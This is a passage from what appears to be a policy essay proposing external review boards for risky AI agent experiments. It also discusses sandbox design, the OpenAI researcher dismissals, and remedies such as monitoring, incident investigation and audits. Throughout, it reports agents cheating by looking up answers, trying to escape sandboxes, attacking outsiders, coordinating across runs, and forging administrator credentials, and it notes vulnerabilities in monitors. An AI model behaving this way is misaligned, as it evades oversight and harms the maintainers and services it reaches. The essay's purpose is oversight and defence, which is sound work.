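Tight containment can make a test less informative. Agents may need to look up documentation or download tools to show what they can do, as a human attacker would. If a sealed test underestimates a model, the developer may release it with weak safeguards, which could expose far more people than the test would have. Before refusing live access, a board should consider this risk as well as the danger of an escape.

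Testers can recover much of the lost realism by copying the relevant parts of the internet into the sandbox, such as software packages and manuals, and by building imitation companies for the agent to attack. OpenAI now has offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. This is decent evidence that much of this work can happen offline, because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and so has a strong reason to keep their training realistic, although its decision came after several embarrassing incidents. AISI has chosen finer network controls for its hacking tests, hoping to keep the access an agent needs while blocking the rest.

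An open connection can also make a score less accurate. OpenAI found that most cheating in the training runs behind its research model involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Searching the web is a normal part of hacking, but a criminal attacking a new target won't find a published solution. If an agent finds the answer to a test task online, its score is weak evidence of whether it could have broken in unaided.

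But closing the network can make a task impossible. In OpenAI's spreadsheet task, the agent could not open the linked files, so it looked for a way out of the sandbox. Testers should check that a task is still solvable after they close the network. If it needs files from the internet, they should put copies inside the sandbox or drop the task.

Another objection is that an agent may recognise a simulation and behave differently. This is less of a problem for measuring skill than for measuring restraint, because breaking into a faithful copy of a server takes much the same skill as breaking into the original. But AISI's investigators saw Mythos 5 attack outsiders in simulated versions of the July test, so a closed environment can reproduce some of the worst behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* recommends treating such attacks as important evidence of alignment failures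 even if the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

Closed tests can reveal that an agent is unsafe to put online, but good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence and cannot establish that the agent is safe. An agent might leave a fake maintainer alone because it respects the limits of the test, or because it suspects that someone is watching.

CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems, and should not try to after the recent containment failures. It wants evaluators to disclose the limitations of their results. Evaluators who report a hacking score should therefore state whether the agent had internet access, and a developer that uses a score from a sealed test to choose safeguards should allow for the agent being more capable outside the test.

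A live experiment is most justified when closed tests have failed to answer the question. The team should first run the agent in a realistic simulation and fix any problems it finds. It could then ask an outside board to approve a few runs on live systems whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person watching each run.

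## Who would sit on a board, and whether it would be worth the delay

The riskiest agent experiments, in which a capable agent could reach live systems, would need approval from a board outside the organisation that runs them. No existing body is ready to give this approval. Developers' safety committees know the most about these experiments but answer to executives, while outsiders who could judge more freely depend on developers for access.

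### Where a board could sit

| Location | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | High | Full | Low | Only if executives cannot overrule it |
| Shared across the industry | High | Limited, because members compete | Moderate | Whatever members accept, unless the law makes them join |
| Outside evaluator | High, but few people | Whatever the developer grants | Moderate | None without a contract or law |
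| Government | Varies by country | Can demand it, with a suitable law | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Strong, with a suitable law |

A board inside the company could see everything and question the team at any time, but it might not be able to stop a test that executives wanted. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about one such warning. The letter says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, and the employees had no power to act on the problem themselves. The lawmakers took their account of this exchange from The New York Times, so it is second-hand, but it fits the missing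 monitors in July.

Executives can also reorganise an internal body. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Either way, management decides whom these assessors report to. An internal board is still reasonable for less dangerous work, where speed matters more.

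A board shared by several developers could grow out of the industry-wide safety pact that three state lawmakers called for in September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Its members would know current models, and every company would have a reason to prevent an accident that might bring stricter rules for all of them. But OpenAI probably wouldn't want Anthropic's staff to read about weaknesses in its sandbox, and companies might go easy on each other's protocols, hoping for the same treatment. Full-time reviewers who no longer work for any developer would reduce both problems. A voluntary pact could also do little to stop a member from leaving.

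METR comes closest to the third option, an outside evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how the companies monitored agents. Developers will evidently share secrets with outsiders they trust, but those outsiders then have to protect the secrets. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a board that held every developer's test plans would be a more attractive target.

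Outside evaluators also have little leverage. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that refused one protocol might not get access to the next model. Assessing a model also doesn't give an evaluator a say in how its developer tests it. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, one day before OpenAI's security alert about agents scanning its network.

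Only a government could impose a refusal on a company that had not agreed to accept one, but the United States lacks a suitable agency. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue, in an article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Reviewing a protocol takes much of the same expertise. Britain's AISI has that expertise, but it ran one of the tests that went wrong and could not credibly review its own plans. The best arrangement is probably a board with legal powers that borrows reviewers from evaluators and universities, because the law would then guarantee the reviewers' access even after they refused an experiment.

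### The members

OpenAI's plan for preventing another intrusion covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. OpenAI wrote the plan for its own engineers, but a board would need expertise in roughly the same areas.

A network security specialist would ask what the package server connected to and would want every route out of the sandbox tested. An alignment researcher, who studies why models depart from their developers' intentions, would look at the agents' behaviour as well as the security hole they used. The people leading OpenAI's response on 5 July treated the problem as a compromised server. Someone who studied agents would have been more likely to ask why supposedly separate runs were leaving each other notes.

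The incident responder matters most when a team wants to restart an experiment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. A responder would therefore ask what else the agents could have left on the system, because revoking the credentials staff knew about would not be enough.

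The board also needs someone who designs evaluations and can spot an impossible task or a scorer that does not match the instructions. Some proposals would also require knowledge of how to handle undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One developer dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the money but would mean using a capable agent against live systems.

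A board of seven might have five specialists and two people who represent outsiders. One could be an open-source maintainer, nominated by software projects rather than by the developer under review. The other could come from a company that hosts code or models, or from an agency that protects public services, since their staff would have to clean up after an intrusion. Both should have a vote, and at least one should have to be present for the board to approve a high-risk experiment on live systems.

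These two people could not consent on behalf of everyone with a server, but they could ask whom an agent might contact, how that person would recognise the test, and whom that person could call to stop it. Hugging Face had no number to call in July. The developer could answer these questions without revealing details of the model's training. The board should pay its maintainer, because many maintainers work unpaid and the Linux affair took up a great deal of maintainers' time.

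### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a well-chosen board would depend on employees who can speak to it openly. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

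OpenAI said in a public statement that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the decision to METR.

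Korbak says that OpenAI did make that link, verbally but never in writing, by citing how Korbak communicated with METR as the reason. Korbak's answer was "Talking to METR was my job." In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still developing its policies during the inquiry, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood.

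METR plays a smaller part in the other two explanations. Balesni had been talking to outsiders about an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and the letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which Wang had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove.

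Constantin also reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. METR's statement, which beSpacific (2026) reproduces, names Greenblatt as one of the three outsiders who had worked at OpenAI's offices on the Hugging Face inquiry. Disappearing messages make it hard for a company to check what its staff have shared, but they do not show that anyone shared a secret, and the researchers deny having done so. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished the researchers for being in contact with METR or for handling information carelessly during that contact.

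A board would need protection in either case. If OpenAI is right, staff needed a clear rule on what they could share and a channel that kept a record. If Korbak is right, the company removed the person the investigators relied on and never explained why in writing. Developers should agree on rules for contact between staff and the board before a review begins, let any employee reach the board through a recorded channel, and give the board written reasons if they replace its main contact. Board members should have fixed terms that the developer cannot cut short.

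The letter asks OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. Its signatories feared that their dismissal might become an excuse to limit METR's work. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitors by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. Cooperation had therefore not ended completely, although some or all of the testing may have happened before the dismissals. The House Democrats want Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Such a promise is weaker than a legal right, because the employer also decides whether someone has broken its confidentiality rules.

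### The case against a board

Delay is the most serious objection, because it could make a developer's models less safe. If tests need approval and training doesn't, a model keeps improving while the people trying to measure its dangers wait. Axios reports that some outside testers already get days instead of weeks before a release, so a two-week review could use up all their time. The company might then release the model with weaker evidence about what it can do. In that case, the review would have exposed far more people to a poorly tested model than it protected from the test.

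That would be a good reason to reject a board that reviewed only evaluations and left release dates unchanged. Rules based on an agent's reach would also cover training, so a team could not avoid them by calling its work something else. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, has argued that a misaligned model will already "cause harm during training or internal evals". Developers should also postpone a release if a necessary safety test is waiting for approval, or the time for testing will always be cut to meet the launch date.

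Most protocols could be approved without a full board meeting. As on animal committees, one qualified member could approve a protocol, with a target of two working days, or send it to the full board. The board could also give standing approval to a class of work, such as offline hacking tests. That approval would lapse if the model or network changed or a serious alert came in.

AISI's pause suggests that even a fairly slow board could save time overall by catching only a small share of bad plans. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about 60 days after the July incident. If a tester in that position had ten evaluations under way, it would lose 600 evaluation-days. A seven-day review of each protocol would save time if it prevented one such pause for every 85 protocols or so, and a two-day review would need to prevent only one in 300. The ten evaluations are an assumption,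 and this rough estimate leaves out the reviewers' pay and the harm to outsiders.

Opponents can also say that reviewers would not know enough. Developers release new models within weeks of each other, and most people who understand the latest ones work for the companies that make them. Nobody reading OpenAI's protocol in April would have predicted a message board shared by hundreds of agents. Evaluators are also struggling to keep up. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced", even though METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

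A board would certainly miss some new behaviour. But many of the questions that mattered in 2026 were old, such as whether a supposedly closed network was closed, and reviewers can demand a test result instead of relying on their own predictions. A board shared by several companies could also compare their incidents. If it had heard about an open connection in one customer's Irregular environment, it could have asked the other customers to check theirs. Short terms would help keep members' knowledge current, provided members do not review a company they expect to join next.

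Even competent reviewers may approve nearly everything, as animal committees do. After an intrusion, a company could show the approval to a court or to the public, and its managers might feel less responsible for their own decisions. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted in Governance Intelligence, argues, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". If there were a board, everyone involved in that decision could blame the board.

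The best defence against empty approval is to require the person who asks to switch the safeguards off to sign the request by name, and to provide by law that approval does not excuse negligence. The board should publish its refusals and the changes it requires, after a delay if they contain secrets, and organisers should sometimes test it with unsafe proposals, as Raftari suggests. These measures would make empty approval easier to detect but would not guarantee good judgement. If a board repeatedly missed the faults planted in test proposals, the government should replace its members or close it.

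Finally, an American or British board could not bind developers in other countries. A company might move its tests abroad, or fall behind a rival that faced no review. Blaine Dillingham of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, notes in another context that leading labs think caution could make them lose a race worth trillions of dollars. A government could reduce the risk of companies moving their tests by applying its rule to any company that sells in its market, wherever the experiment takes place. It could do much less about a rival that sells only in other markets.

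Even so, a national board would protect outsiders from the experiments it covered, and Hugging Face would have benefited from a better-contained test whatever foreign developers were doing. A two-day check is unlikely to decide a race, and it is far shorter than the pause in training that followed OpenAI's intrusion. The objection is stronger against a slow board that required meetings for routine work, but a government should then speed up the board before exempting companies from it.

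### What other remedies would reach

Several other remedies are under discussion, and each would prevent or repair some harms that a board would miss.

| Remedy | What it reaches that a board would not | What a board reaches that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls and live monitoring | Unexpected behaviour during a run | A team's choice to leave the monitor off |
| Independent investigation | Causes in a model's training that no protocol mentions | The first intrusion, before anyone is harmed |
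| Mandatory reporting | Near misses in work that never went to a board | Foreseeable contact with strangers |
| Audits | Bad habits across many experiments | One unusual experiment between audits |
| Liability | Financial losses from experiments nobody reviewed | Deception or intrusion that causes little financial loss |

OpenAI has put much of its effort into engineering. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is strengthening monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development. Live monitors can raise an alarm while agents are running, which a board cannot do. But METR's three-week test in October found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, and a similar test at Anthropic in March had found some there too. Monitors also work only when they are switched on, and OpenAI had left its existing ones off in July. A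 developer that can start with only a monitor or a review board should build the monitor, then use prior review to make sure teams switch it on.

On 28 July, METR proposed that companies log incidents of agent misbehaviour and send the most serious ones to independent researchers, who would lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first covers which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people, worked together or would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

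Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A deeper inquiry might also remove parts of the training data and measure how the model changes. METR got less than this at OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded the company's planned remedies, so METR could not answer one of the main questions in its proposal.

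These investigations can take weeks or months, so only a few incidents can get one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. At a month each, one team would need more than three and a half years to investigate them all. A company choosing which cases to investigate may prefer the less embarrassing ones. A chart in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it tried to hide. A regulator could use the same two measures to set a threshold above which an independent investigation is compulsory.

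Arnold and Llerena would give this work to a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand evidence. Clearly defined events would trigger an investigation, and the law would protect some confidential information. The body could examine agents' behaviour and managers' decisions, including why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. It could also send its findings to a review board, which would then know what to look for in the next protocol.

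An investigator first needs to hear about the incident. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* finds that the July breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Even when these laws apply, they require little more than a summary. A lower threshold would bring in more reports, some of them trivial, but a company could submit a short form for an escape that harmed nobody and a full account for an intrusion. If the law required companies to notify victims as well as the government, reporting would also help victims who had not noticed a break-in.

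Companies that signed the White House accord are hiring outside auditors. A draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Dillingham explains in *Control Failure* that a federal centre would license independent auditors with access to developers' internal systems. They would carry out audits twice a year unless the centre's director later required more. Dillingham thinks that is too slow and wants experts to monitor developers continuously. The July case supports this view, because the breach came two weeks after the alert on 27 June, and a brief audit every six months has only about a one in 13 chance of falling within any given two weeks.

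Liability would cover experiments that no board or auditor had reviewed, though victims can have trouble recovering purely financial losses. Dillingham also mentions requiring developers to buy insurance, with premiums based on risk audits, as the nuclear industry does. An insurer could charge more for agents with internet access or refuse to cover a test without a working monitor. It would have less reason to worry about an agent that deceived a volunteer maintainer without causing an expensive claim, so the maintainer would still need a representative on the board.
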